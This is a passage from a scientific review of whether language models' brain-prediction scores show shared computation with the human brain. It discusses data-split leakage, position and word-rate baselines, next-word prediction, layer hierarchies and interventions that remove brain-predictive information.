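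Part of the original difference between unidirectional and bidirectional transformers came from using the activations for the last token, which in Pereira2018 is always a full stop. With that method, unidirectional transformers scored significantly higher in 51% of pairwise comparisons, even when the splits were contiguous. The share fell below 10% with averaging or summing the activations across tokens, or with the best method for each model.

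The most important change concerns next-word prediction, which Hadidi and colleagues reexamined in 36 of the original models, using the original measurements of how well they predict words. Across all 36, better word predictors still had higher brain scores. But without the two static embeddings, which do badly on both measures, the correlation was no longer significant on any of the three datasets when each model used its best method. The apparent trend was mostly a gap between static embeddings and the other models. Schrimpf and colleagues' own data therefore do not reliably show the correlation behind their argument for predictive processing.

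They had also reported that models which score well on one dataset tend to score well on the others. Without the static embeddings, this was true in only one of nine comparisons.

### Sentence length, position and single words

A contiguous split keeps a test sentence's neighbours out of the training data, but it doesn't remove features that recur across passages. Every passage has a first sentence, for example, and sentences vary in length. If the brain responds differently to first sentences or long sentences, a regression can learn this from one set of passages and use it to predict responses to another.

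Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from position and word rate. For Pereira2018, it uses each sentence's position in its passage and its number of words. For Fedorenko2016, it uses each word's position in its sentence and includes a value that rises from the first word to the eighth. For Blank2014, it uses signals that rise at the start of each story and then level off, plus the number of words in each two-second stretch.

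This baseline scored about as well as static embeddings on Pereira2018, rivalled the contextual models on Fedorenko2016 and beat them on Blank2014. It accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% in Blank2014. In Pereira2018, where adding static word embeddings improved the baseline, the two together accounted for over 85%. Adding GPT-2 XL to these predictors significantly improved the prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels in Pereira2018, 4.7% of electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and none of the regions in Blank2014. Three other models, including a Llama model from 2024, gave similar results.

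Feghhi and colleagues had earlier added the features one group at a time, which shows more clearly how much of the overlap involves language. The percentages below are for contiguous splits. Each is the share of the variance GPT-2 XL explains in Pereira2018 that a given set of features also explains.

| Features in the regression | 96 passages, 9 people | 72 passages, 6 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
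| Plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus vectors for the sense of each word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

After length and position, the largest gain comes from static word vectors, which carry information about language. GPT-2 XL's success on Pereira2018 therefore reflects language as well as the experiment's design. But most of that success requires only information about which words a sentence contains. The sense vectors, which distinguish a computer mouse from the animal, and the grammatical structure added in the last row together contribute less than 10 percentage points in either experiment.

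GPT-2 XL explained only 3.2% of the variance in the larger experiment and 3.7% in the smaller one, so the part that simpler features could not explain is roughly 0.3% of the variance in one and less than 0.1% in the other.

The order of the rows affects the percentages because any variance that two groups of features both explain is attributed to the simpler group, which comes first. Position may also reflect language. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted this as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts from one to eight predicts the same rise without representing any meaning. The overlap with position therefore shows that a simple explanation is sufficient, but that explanation may still be wrong.

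Hadidi and colleagues had the same difficulty with grammar. To isolate grammar, they replaced the content words in each sentence with others of the same grammatical type and averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over 100 such variants. Position and word rate accounted for over 80% of what these averages explained, and adding the averages to those two predictors improved the prediction in almost no voxels. They conclude that Pereira2018 is poorly suited to showing which aspects of language a model's brain score reflects.

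Two of the earlier results still hold. With two of the three ways of combining tokens, GPT-2 XL scored significantly higher on Pereira2018 than the combined baseline of position, word rate and static embeddings. Contextual models also scored higher than static embeddings on all three datasets. Some of this advantage may come from position, however, because GPT-2, unlike a static embedding, has information about where a word occurs.

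### Why untrained models score above chance

Position and word rate also explain the scores of untrained models, which Schrimpf and colleagues had credited to the transformer architecture. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained on each dataset.

Feghhi and colleagues describe how an untrained network can still carry information about a sentence's position in its passage. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token for its position in the text. Even when these vectors are random, the same position always gets the same vector, so sentences at the same place in different passages have similar activations.

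An untrained language model can encode sentence length because a function in its first layer lets positive values through more readily than negative ones. Random inputs average zero before the function and slightly more than zero after it, so each token carries a small positive shift. Summing the tokens of a sentence also sums these shifts, so a sentence of twenty tokens has a larger total than one of ten. This is enough for the model to score above chance.

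### How far the criticism extends

All of these reanalyses concern three small datasets. Nastase reviewed a preprint of the 2026 paper in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (June 2025). He co-authored several studies of this kind, including the podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues. He calls the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but worries that readers will use it to dismiss the whole field.

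His main reply is that most laboratories had already avoided the mistake. He checked some papers and found that the studies by Caucheteux and colleagues used contiguous splits, as did the studies from Hasson's group that Nastase worked on. Huth's group typically tests on a story absent from the training data. He says this selection is biased because he drew it from work he knows. But a wider count in the published paper supports him, since only one of 28 language encoding studies on other datasets used shuffled splits.

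Nastase also argues that a result can be true even if it fails on these three datasets. They have few participants, and the isolated sentences and short passages in two of them may not engage people much. Caucheteux and King found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in about 100 people. Antonello and Huth found it in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories, but Antonello and Huth doubt the link shows that the brain is predicting words.

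In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed eight models through training. Language modelling performance was strongly related to brain scores over roughly the first 2 billion tokens, but the relation weakened as training continued towards 300 billion. This fits Caucheteux and King's finding that the best word predictors do not have the highest brain scores.

The choice of voxels may also favour simple baselines. The localizer selects voxels by how strongly they respond to sentences, but an encoding model needs responses that vary between sentences. A voxel that responded strongly but equally to every sentence would be selected, yet it would give a language model no variation to predict. Nastase suggests that the selected voxels might be unusually easy to model with position and word rate. Hadidi and colleagues accept this as a limitation but note that activity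 in these regions does vary reliably between sentences.

Small datasets also put language models at a disadvantage. Even with ridge regression, GPT-2 XL may predict less well than word counts partly because a few hundred sentences are too few to estimate a weight for each of its 1,600 features. Feghhi and colleagues had already acknowledged that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in datasets with many hours of recordings per person.

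The published paper responds to several points in the review. It limits its conclusions to the three datasets and describes the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. It also corrects two choices that Nastase had questioned. The researchers now scale the features using only the training data, and they no longer set negative scores in individual voxels to zero before averaging. The main results remained after these corrections.

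The basic correspondence between models and brains remains well supported after the review and the reanalysis. It appears in many studies that used contiguous splits, where leakage cannot explain it. Simpler explanations have been ruled out less thoroughly. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have controlled for word rate and the sounds of speech, as Nastase points out, but Hadidi and colleagues found few that controlled for position. The position signal that Antonello and colleagues removed from their test stories may also be present in other story datasets.

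### Models trained on proteins

Another way to test whether language matters is to keep the type of model and change its training data. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) compared text models with three transformers trained on protein sequences. The protein models learn to fill in missing amino acids, much as a bidirectional text model learns to fill in missing words.

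Parra used data from the smaller Pereira2018 experiment, which had six participants and 243 sentences, and divided each correlation by a ceiling of 0.32. The protein models scored at most 0.03. The weakest text model in the comparison, the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.23.

This is good evidence against the deflationary explanation that any large trained transformer provides enough numbers for a regression to find a match. It is weaker evidence about what the text models get right. A protein model's vocabulary consists of amino acids, so it has no useful way to represent English words. Its low score may therefore reflect only the loss of word identity, which static embeddings already supply.

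The protein models' low scores also don't show that length and position contribute little to other models' scores. For the protein models and the bidirectional text models, Parra used the activations of one special token that stands for the whole sentence. Length doesn't accumulate there as it does in a sum over all the tokens.

Parra also removed position information from the text models, which lowered scores by up to 0.4. He interprets the drop as a sign that sentence structure matters for brain correspondence. That may be right, but the scores would also drop if they depended partly on position itself. A model that learned to rely on position information also processes text badly without it, so the test changes several things at once.

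Parra fitted the regression on five 80/20 splits but does not specify whether sentences from the same passage stayed together. Unidirectional models scored higher than bidirectional ones, and most models scored highest in their final layers, which resembles what Hadidi and colleagues found with shuffled splits. This resemblance doesn't prove leakage, particularly since Parra averaged the tokens in unidirectional models but used the special token in bidirectional ones. Leakage by itself would not explain why text models did so much better than protein models, but the size of that difference needs to be confirmed with whole passages held out.

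### A test that every comparison failed

The most sweeping negative result comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*. Jia proposes a framework called L-PACT, which sets four requirements for claiming more than a statistical correspondence:

- The model's features must predict held-out brain activity better than simple nuisance features and better than every control.
- The model's pattern of similarity to different recording sites must resemble the pattern that brain sites show among themselves.
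- Removing one kind of information from the features, such as how surprising each word is, must damage the matching predictions more than the others.
- The result must come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings.

Each requirement counts as 1 if a comparison meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The verdict is the product

*G* = *g*₁*g*₂*g*₃*g*₄*cρ*

where *c* records whether the result survives the controls and *ρ* whether it replicates across recordings. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so a high prediction score can't make up for a failure elsewhere. Jia applied the framework to three datasets, and all 146 combined comparisons failed.

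The controls are demanding and well chosen. Some are random features with the same number of dimensions or the same autocorrelation as the model's features. Others scramble the order of the words or reverse the context. A circular shift keeps the model's real activations but moves them in time, so they no longer match what the person was hearing. If the shifted activations predict brain activity as well as the originals, the prediction cannot depend on the words. Studies that train models on brain recordings shuffle the recordings as a related control.

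But the controls had little to explain, because the features predicted very little even without them. Of the 138 predictive comparisons that Jia scored with a correlation, only 35 were above zero before any control was applied. In the analysis that removed information from the features, the intact features had a mean score of 0.021 on Brain Treebank, which contains recordings from electrodes inside the brain. The mean was −0.014 on the podcast data that Goldstein and colleagues used, and −0.0001 on MEG-MASC, a set of MEG recordings that supplies 134 of the 146 combined comparisons.

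Jia labels all 146 comparisons "control-explained", but "no prediction found" would be more accurate for many of them. Goldstein and colleagues predicted activity in the same podcast data with GPT-2, whereas Jia's podcast comparisons used only DistilGPT-2, a smaller version, and features and recordings already processed for other purposes. The near-zero scores may therefore reflect the limits of this pipeline more than those of language models in general.

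The rule for passing also makes failure likely when the signal is weak, because the real features must beat the best of about eight controls. If all nine sets of scores were noise, the real features would come first only about one time in nine. When Jia replaced the best control with the average of the top three, 25 of 414 predictive comparisons and 435 of 2,304 comparisons of similarity patterns passed their stage. None passed all the requirements together, so the overall result is still negative, though less strongly than under the original rule.

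Jia checked that the framework can return a positive result. A simulation with an artificial signal met every requirement, but its features predicted the simulated brain with a score of 0.99, far above anything in real recordings of language, so it shows only that the procedure can find a very strong signal. Recordings from Brain Treebank passed the test of similarity patterns when Jia compared one run with another. In the podcast data, however, comparisons between one person's brain and another's failed overall. If human brains also fail a test, a language model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model is unlike them.

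Jia also tested only six models, ranging from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, all small by 2026 standards. After all the checks, each dataset provided only one independent unit for estimating uncertainty in the model results. Jia states that the findings do not rule out success with other models or better data. The negative result therefore applies only to these features and recordings, and is no reason to discard positive results from studies whose models did predict held-out activity.

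*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) is more useful for its controls than for its conclusion. It uses the same families of controls with contiguous blocks of test data, and compares each real score with that of the strongest control. These controls would be most informative on the long story recordings, where language models predict brain activity well enough to test how much of the prediction a control can match.

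## Does predicting the brain show that a model computes as the brain does?

Suppose a language model predicts activity in the language network for whole passages that were not used to fit the regression, and that the prediction depends on words and their meanings. The argument for beliefs then needs its third step, the inference that a model that predicts the brain well computes as the brain does.

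Two people can both work out that 12 × 15 is 180 using different intermediate steps, one by adding 15 twelve times and the other by adding 150 and 30. Brain scores compare intermediate states, so they are better evidence of shared computation than matching answers would be, although intermediate states can also match for other reasons.

### Reasoning from a prediction to its cause

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, write out in formal logic how researchers argue from artificial networks to brains. A common version is:

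1. If a model does what people do, it will correlate with brain data.
2. The model correlates with brain data.
3. So the model does what people do.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

Reversing the first premise to "if a model correlates with brain data, it does what people do" makes the argument valid. But the reversed premise is very hard to believe, and Guest and Martin point out that researchers don't treat it as true either. If it were true, a model that did not do what people do could not correlate with brain data. Image-recognition networks sometimes label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after pixel changes that no person can see. Researchers respond by adjusting the network or its training, not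 by concluding that it never correlated with brain data.

Guest and Martin's main example is a pair of clocks with identical faces, one run by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both tell the time, but opening one teaches you nothing about how the other works. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when very different mechanisms can do the same job.

Encoding models compare a language model's internal states with brain activity, but the internal states of two systems can predict each other even if the systems compute differently. The angle of a gear in a mechanical clock and the count stored in a digital clock's chip predict each other because both follow the time of day. Similarly, a language model's internal states and a brain's activity may predict each other because both depend on the story that the model and the brain receive.

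Very few scientific arguments are deductively valid, however, and an argument of this form can still be a good inference to the best explanation (abduction), as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. Guest and Martin accept this, but add that abduction works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that this field does not have them yet.

Probability theory shows how much the choice of rivals matters. Let *S* be the hypothesis of shared computation, *R* a rival explanation and *E* the high brain score. Then

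*P*(*S*|*E*) / *P*(*R*|*E*) = [*P*(*E*|*S*) / *P*(*E*|*R*)] × [*P*(*S*) / *P*(*R*)]

A high brain score favours the hypothesis that a model computes as the brain does, over the rival hypothesis that it computes differently, only to the extent that the first makes the score more likely. Suppose that these are the only two hypotheses, that they start out equally probable, and that a model that computes as the brain does would score high 90% of the time. If a model that computes differently would score high 10% of the time, a high score raises the probability of shared computation from 50% to 90%. If it would score high 80% of the time, the probability rises only to about 53%. A high score is therefore strong evidence of shared computation only if a model that computes differently would probably have scored low.

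### Is the shared computation next-word prediction?

The most specific proposal is that the brain and the model both predict the next word. Schrimpf and colleagues argued for this on the grounds that models that are better at predicting the next word also tend to predict brain activity better. Goldstein and colleagues and Caucheteux and colleagues based their arguments on a link between listeners' brain activity and words they had not yet heard.

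In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth offer a rival explanation. To predict words well, a model has to learn many useful features of language, such as parts of speech, the topic, and which person a pronoun refers to. Other tasks require these features too, so a brain that used them to understand speech would resemble the model even if it never predicted words.

Antonello and Huth compared 97 representations, taken from word embeddings, language models, translation systems and systems that label grammar, with fMRI recordings from five people. As earlier studies had found, representations that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores (*r* = 0.85). They then measured how general each representation was by compressing the relevant information in the words into 20 numbers and testing how well these numbers predicted the other representations. Generality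 also correlated with brain scores (*r* = 0.86), and the two correlations were not significantly different.

For a deliberately absurd third comparison, they measured how well each representation predicted the internal states of an English-to-German translation system, and this correlated with brain scores at 0.78. The reasoning used to support next-word prediction would then imply that the brain listens to English in order to translate it into German, which none of the participants spoke fluently. A common cause is much more plausible, since a representation rich in information about language will do well on all three measures.

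Antonello and Huth acknowledge that these correlations don't establish feature discovery either, so they also compared layers within GPT-2. Next-word prediction improves almost steadily up to the last layer, but the brain score peaks 60% to 80% of the way up and then drops sharply. In the smallest GPT-2, the ninth of twelve layers had the highest brain score. The twelfth layer predicts words better, but adding it to the regression explained no significant further variance anywhere in the cortex.

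This is good evidence that fMRI does not pick up anything like GPT-2's finished prediction. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that the brain predicts, because the brain might predict meanings instead of particular words, or use prediction mainly to learn a language. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but ask its defenders to say what result would count against it. They also accept that fMRI may be too slow to detect predictions, and stress that they have not shown that the brain doesn't predict.

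The signals before word onset are harder to explain away, because they don't depend on ranking models. Antonello and Huth reply that information about the next word may be present for reasons other than prediction. Someone who has heard "the nurse reached for the" is probably already thinking about hospitals, and activity related to hospitals will partly predict the word "syringe" even if the brain isn't trying to guess it. Goldstein and colleagues found that when GPT-2 guessed wrong, the early activity corresponded to its guess and not to the word that followed. This doesn't rule out Antonello and Huth's explanation, because the context also suggests the guessed word.

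More recently, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) scored how much each word in the preceding text contributed to a language model's prediction of the next word and to an encoding model's prediction of brain activity. Their study, *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, used five language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and brain recordings from eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter.

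The words that mattered most for predicting the next word were largely different from those that mattered most for predicting brain activity. Proietti and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of words that two sets share, divided by the number of words in at least one of them. For the words that carried the top 10% of importance or less, the overlap was about 0.1 to 0.2, which was still clearly above chance. Two sets of ten words with three in common would have an overlap of 0.18. Predicting the next word relied mainly on grammatical cues and on words at the very beginning and end of the context, while predicting brain activity drew more on meaning and on story elements such as characters and actions. The main patterns also appeared in a second dataset of spoken stories.

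Some of this difference may arise because each scan covers many words, whereas next-word prediction concerns only one. Proietti and colleagues obtained similar results when they shortened the time window, so this is less likely to explain the whole difference. They suggest only that both tasks start from the same activations, which the model learned by predicting words, but use different parts of them. This fits feature discovery well, because next-word prediction can explain how a model acquired its features even if it isn't the computation that the model shares with the brain.

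### Do a model's layers correspond to stages in the brain?

Another proposal is that language models and the brain process language in a similar order. The brain processes speech in stages, from sound to words to the events of a story, and a transformer works layer by layer. Several studies have reported that deeper layers best predict regions further along in the brain's processing. If that pattern is general, shared information alone would not easily explain it.

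Yang, He and colleagues (2026, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*) looked for this pattern in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They predicted activity in each of 416 brain regions from each of the 12 layers of multilingual BERT, a bidirectional transformer trained on many languages. They used contiguous splits, holding out one complete recording run of about ten minutes at a time for testing.

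The model predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, but its layers did not correspond to stages in the brain. Most pairs of layers predicted activity about equally well in most regions, even though the activations changed steadily from layer to layer. Within one language, each region's best layer was fairly stable when the researchers resampled the participants, but the regions where it was stable in one language had almost no relation to those in another. GPT-2 gave similar results on the English recordings. Mistral, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, showed bigger differences between layers, but only in limited areas and with no simple progression.

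Context improved BERT's predictions of brain activity, although static word vectors from a system called FastText predicted it as well as BERT or slightly better. Yang and colleagues compared BERT's last layer with its own input vectors, which do not yet reflect context. The last layer scored higher and explained additional variance in 46 regions, while the input vectors added nothing significant in any region. FastText and BERT differ in many ways besides context, so FastText's performance need not contradict the well-supported advantage of context.

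The effect of context was likely to be weak in this study because BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and the story is simple and mostly told in order. Averaging over large regions can also hide differences between layers. The scores were very low, peaking at 0.038 in the best-predicted network, and were highest in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. A text model has no access to sound, so some of the prediction may come from features that accompany speech, such as word rate. Every layer can carry word rate, which alone could make the layers look alike.

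The study weakens the claim that a transformer's layers correspond to a sequence of regions across the brain, because a real correspondence should not vanish when the language or the model changes. fMRI is too slow to test the narrower finding from electrodes that the order of layers matches the order of activity over time in Broca's area, so the study doesn't refute that finding.

### Word meaning without grammar, and without words

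Processing a sentence involves combining its words, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words but mean different things. If a brain score showed that a model and the brain combine words in the same way, the score should fall sharply when the model loses the information about how the words fit together.

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-2 XL and the Pereira2018 recordings. The people in the scanner had read normal sentences, such as "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen", but the researchers gave the model altered versions. In different conditions, they swapped neighbouring words, reversed the word order, kept only the nouns, or kept only function words such as "in", "every" and "that". They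 also replaced sentences with paraphrases, other sentences on the same topic, or unrelated sentences.

The meanings of content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, contributed much more to the brain score than word order or function words did. This held whether the researchers fitted the regression on the original sentences or on the altered ones. A model can therefore keep much of its score on these data without the information that distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

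Kauf and colleagues split the data as Schrimpf and colleagues did, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both the training and test data. Unlike a string of function words such as "in every to that", content words such as "beekeeper" and "pollen" reveal which passage a sentence comes from, so this leakage could exaggerate the importance of content words. The conclusion probably still holds, because it agrees with what Feghhi and colleagues found using contiguous splits.

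Language models can help predict the brain's response to a sentence even without its original wording. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning*, generated up to 70 paraphrases of each sentence, ran them through language models and averaged the resulting embeddings. On the Pereira2018 dataset, the averaged embeddings predicted activity in the language areas better as they added paraphrases. With the strongest language models, these averages sometimes predicted it better than embeddings of the original sentences did. Paraphrases that included details a reader might assume, such as maple syrup on a pancake, improved the predictions further.

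They also used an image generator to turn each sentence into as many as 100 pictures, which they gave to vision models. With averaging over many pictures, the vision models sometimes predicted activity in the brain's language areas better than some language models did. Several of these vision models had learned from images alone and had never processed a sentence or predicted a word, so they cannot be using the brain's procedure for reading.

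Saha and colleagues also used a dataset in which people read captions of real photographs before seeing them. Embeddings of the photographs predicted brain activity during the reading. An image generator's processing of the sentences can't explain this result, though one could argue that it explains the result with generated images. The simplest explanation is that the sentences and images share content. If a sentence is about a boy eating pancakes, anything that represents boys and pancakes has something in common with the reader's brain activity.

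This explanation holds less well for a set of 1,000 short and often abstract sentences, where paraphrases helped less and the exact wording remained the best predictor. Saha and colleagues conclude that activity in the language areas has two components, a larger one that reflects content in almost any form and a smaller one that depends on the wording. The smaller component is the better place to look for shared ways of processing language, but a high overall score is least informative about it.

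### A flexible regression can pick the wrong model

Researchers often compare many models and treat the one with the highest score as the most brain-like. This assumes that the score can distinguish between models. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) distinguishes the model of brain function, such as GPT-2, from the mapping model, the regression fitted between GPT-2's features and the recordings. A brain score depends on both, so a flexible mapping can hide differences between models.

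A little algebra shows why. Let *X* be the activations of one model, and suppose that a second model's activations are *Z* = *XM*, where *M* is any invertible matrix. Whatever the first model predicts with weights *w*, the second predicts equally well with weights *M*⁻¹*w*, because

*Z*(*M*⁻¹*w*) = *XMM*⁻¹*w* = *Xw*

Ordinary regression cannot distinguish these two models, and ridge regression can do so only through its penalty on large weights. Yet the models may have computed *X* and *Z* by completely different steps. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) defines a representation as "linearly readable information". By this definition, a good score does show that the model and the brain share some representations, but the definition leaves out how either produced the information.

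Real models are rarely exact linear copies of each other, so the practical question is how often the regression picks the wrong one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this for 20 vision models. They used a dataset in which people had looked at three photographs at a time and chosen the odd one out. The test had four stages:

1. Fit a linear transformation for each model, so that it predicts people's choices as well as possible.
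2. Pick one fitted model and let it generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show.
3. Fit all 20 original models to the artificial choices from scratch.
4. Check whether the model that generated the choices also predicts them best.

In step 4 the right answer is known, which is never the case with real brains. Guessing would be correct 5% of the time. The procedure identified the right model less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, since the procedure often picked one model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, for data that other models had generated.

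Reducing every model to the same number of features did not help. Allowing the transformation less freedom made the models easier to tell apart, but it made predictions of human choices much less accurate. Avitan and Golan therefore describe a trade-off between predicting well and identifying the right model.

They simulated behaviour, not brain activity, and they say that their results can't be used to judge how severe the problem is for brain recordings. Recordings contain many continuous measurements, which might make models easier to tell apart, but they are also noisy and usually cover far fewer stimuli. The simulation was easier than real research in one respect, because the true model was always among the 43 candidates, whereas no one expects any language model to be the true model of the human brain.

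### Matching a region and matching its relations

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test based on the same kinds of comparison. They compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching about 1,100 three-second videos. Many very different models tied for the top scores. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did, so by the usual standard they had no room to improve.

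The new test relies on each brain region having its own pattern of similarity to all the others. In an invented example with two people, Ann and Ben, activity in Ann's V1, the first visual area of the cortex, has a similarity score of 0.8 with Ben's V1, 0.7 with his V2, the neighbouring area, and 0.2 with his face area, which responds to faces. A model layer that scores 0.8 with all three of Ben's areas matches V1 perfectly on the usual measure. But it doesn't resemble V1, because V1 doesn't contain the information that the face area computes. Höfling and colleagues calculate the whole pattern for each region and each model, and then correlate the model's pattern with the region's.

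The patterns were very consistent from person to person, and for some regions they also matched anatomical connections in a separate group of 1,065 people. No model reproduced a person's patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest overall scores, reproduced the patterns of most regions poorly. The models that tied on the usual scores differed clearly in how well they reproduced the patterns.

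Jia's tests of language models included a similar requirement, but some comparisons between human brains failed too, so a model's failure meant little. Here the comparisons between human brains passed, so the models' failure is much more informative. Differences in visual computation may not explain all of it, though, because two people who watch the same video also move their eyes and shift their attention in similar ways, and a vision model does neither.

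This study and the model-recovery study both concern vision, so similar work on language could turn out differently. But language researchers use the same kind of regression, and just as very different vision models scored about equally well, Hadidi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any type of contextual language model. Höfling and colleagues suggest that a good score may be enough to make a model a useful tool for predicting brain activity, but that claims that it works like the brain need stronger evidence, including experiments that intervene on the system.

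### The argument from convergence

A better argument for shared computation starts from the problem that the brain and the model both have to solve, with brain-prediction scores serving only as confirmation. Text contains a lot of information about the world because people write about what happens in it, such as ice melting or debts falling due. A system that can continue almost any text must keep track of much of what a reader does, such as which things exist, what they are like, and who did what to whom.

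Höfling and colleagues discuss the contravariance principle, which holds that the more demanding a task is, the fewer solutions it has. There are countless ways to handle a hundred sentences, including memorising them, but far fewer ways for a system with a limited number of units to handle nearly every sentence that people write. On this view, brain and model should arrive at similar solutions even though no one designed the model to resemble a brain.

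The convergence argument is a serious reply to the example of the clocks, because understanding language, unlike telling the time, is not an easy task that many mechanisms can do. If good solutions are similar, models with different designs should predict the brain about equally well, and vision models should have something in common with the language areas. Both findings otherwise look like problems. The argument also doesn't affirm the consequent, because convergence gives a reason to think shared computation likely before anyone records a brain.

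It is hard to say what brains and models converge on. Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and vision models acquire similar general-purpose features because both adapt to regularities in natural scenes, but they could still use those features in quite different ways. Similarly, most of what language models and brain recordings demonstrably share concerns the meanings of words and the topic of a passage. There is much less evidence that models and brains combine words or order their processing steps in the same way.

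The principle also implies that systems should become more alike as they get better at the task. In vision, Höfling and colleagues cite recent evidence that further gains in performance no longer bring models closer to the brain. In language the evidence is mixed. Larger models tend to have higher brain scores, but the best word predictors do not always have the highest scores. The limits of regression may explain some of this, and the tasks themselves may also differ. A model that predicts internet text has to learn the wording of cookie notices and the format of football results, which hardly matter to a human listener.

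*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) tested how closely vision models match the brain. It translated the models' activations into a person's brain responses and tried to identify which of 515 pictures the person had seen. With a strict mapping, which leaves the geometry of the activations largely intact, the best result put the right picture first 29% of the time. Ridge regression, which can stretch and reweight the model's features, raised this to 51%. Matching one person's brain to another's, with a different procedure, reached 82%. These figures are far above chance, so the models and the brains must have a good deal in common. But much of the match appeared only with ridge regression, and even then people resembled each other more than any model resembled them.

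Convergence therefore makes it reasonable to expect that a capable language model represents many of the same things as a human reader. But its brain score would be almost the same whether or not it also processes them in the same way.

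## What happens to a model when its similarity to the brain is changed on purpose?

Brain scores are correlations, so even a high score doesn't show whether the model uses the information it shares with the brain. To find out, researchers have to change how similar the model is to the brain and see what else changes.

### Changing the length of a model's reasoning

A recent dispute about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, shows what an intervention can add to a correlation and how it can go wrong. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues in Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT compared the number of tokens in these steps with the time people spend on the same problems. MIT News reported that the "cost of thinking" is similar for models and people. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, across seven tasks, DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated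 with human response times at 0.57 on average within a task and at 0.97 between tasks.

One possible explanation for this is that the model, like a person, has to do more work on harder problems. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested that explanation by changing how long another model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned about six of the tasks, including a condition with no reasoning at all. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six, so the length of the reasoning apparently does little to produce the right answer in those tasks. They suggest that the models may have learned to write more about hard problems because the training examples for such problems were longer.

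Hu and Wang then checked whether the model's effort setting really changes the length of its reasoning. On arithmetic, high effort produced barely more tokens than low effort, so the unchanged accuracy there means very little. Their criticism doesn't apply to the condition with no reasoning at all, so that condition is the best evidence Vankov and colleagues have. The two groups also disagree about whether harder problems take more tokens. Vankov and colleagues found similar counts for adding one-digit and two-digit numbers in a set of 12 problems. Hu and Wang used 168 arithmetic problems and found more tokens for the harder ones in 47 of 48 comparisons.

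The correlation with human response times is probably real, but it doesn't show that models and people work in the same way. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reports that, on the same problem, models use more tokens when they get it wrong than when they get it right, whereas people spend less time when they get it wrong.

Anyone who changes a model's similarity to the brain has to make the same check as Hu and Wang and also ask what else the training changed.

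### Removing what predicts brain activity

In the simplest case, researchers remove one known piece of information from a model. Language models that have processed only text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes how her group located and disrupted the information about word length in such a model. The model could then no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex, because its predictions had relied on the tendency of words with more letters to have more speech sounds.

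Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove everything that predicts activity in the language regions, without specifying what it is. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter and six people reading stories from a radio show. Each model got two outputs, one that predicts words and one that predicts the recordings through a linear map. Training minimises

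*L* = 0.1 *L*(words) + 10 *L*(brain)

where *L*(words) is the usual error in predicting words and *L*(brain) is the average of −*r*² over voxels, *r* being the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Ordinary training would adjust both the linear map and the model to raise *r*². Merlin and Toneva put a "gradient reversal layer" between them, which flips the sign of the correction on its way back into the model. The map keeps learning to predict the brain, while the model changes so as to make that harder. Squaring *r* matters because a model whose predictions correlated at −1 would still contain all the information.

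Merlin and Toneva trained the control models the same way but shuffled the brain images so that they no longer matched the text. This controls for the effects of training on the stories and of the reversal procedure itself. They compared a pair of models only if the "brain-misaligned" one predicted held-out brain activity significantly worse than its control and the two predicted words about equally well. With BERT and the Harry Potter data, recordings from six of the eight participants produced such pairs.

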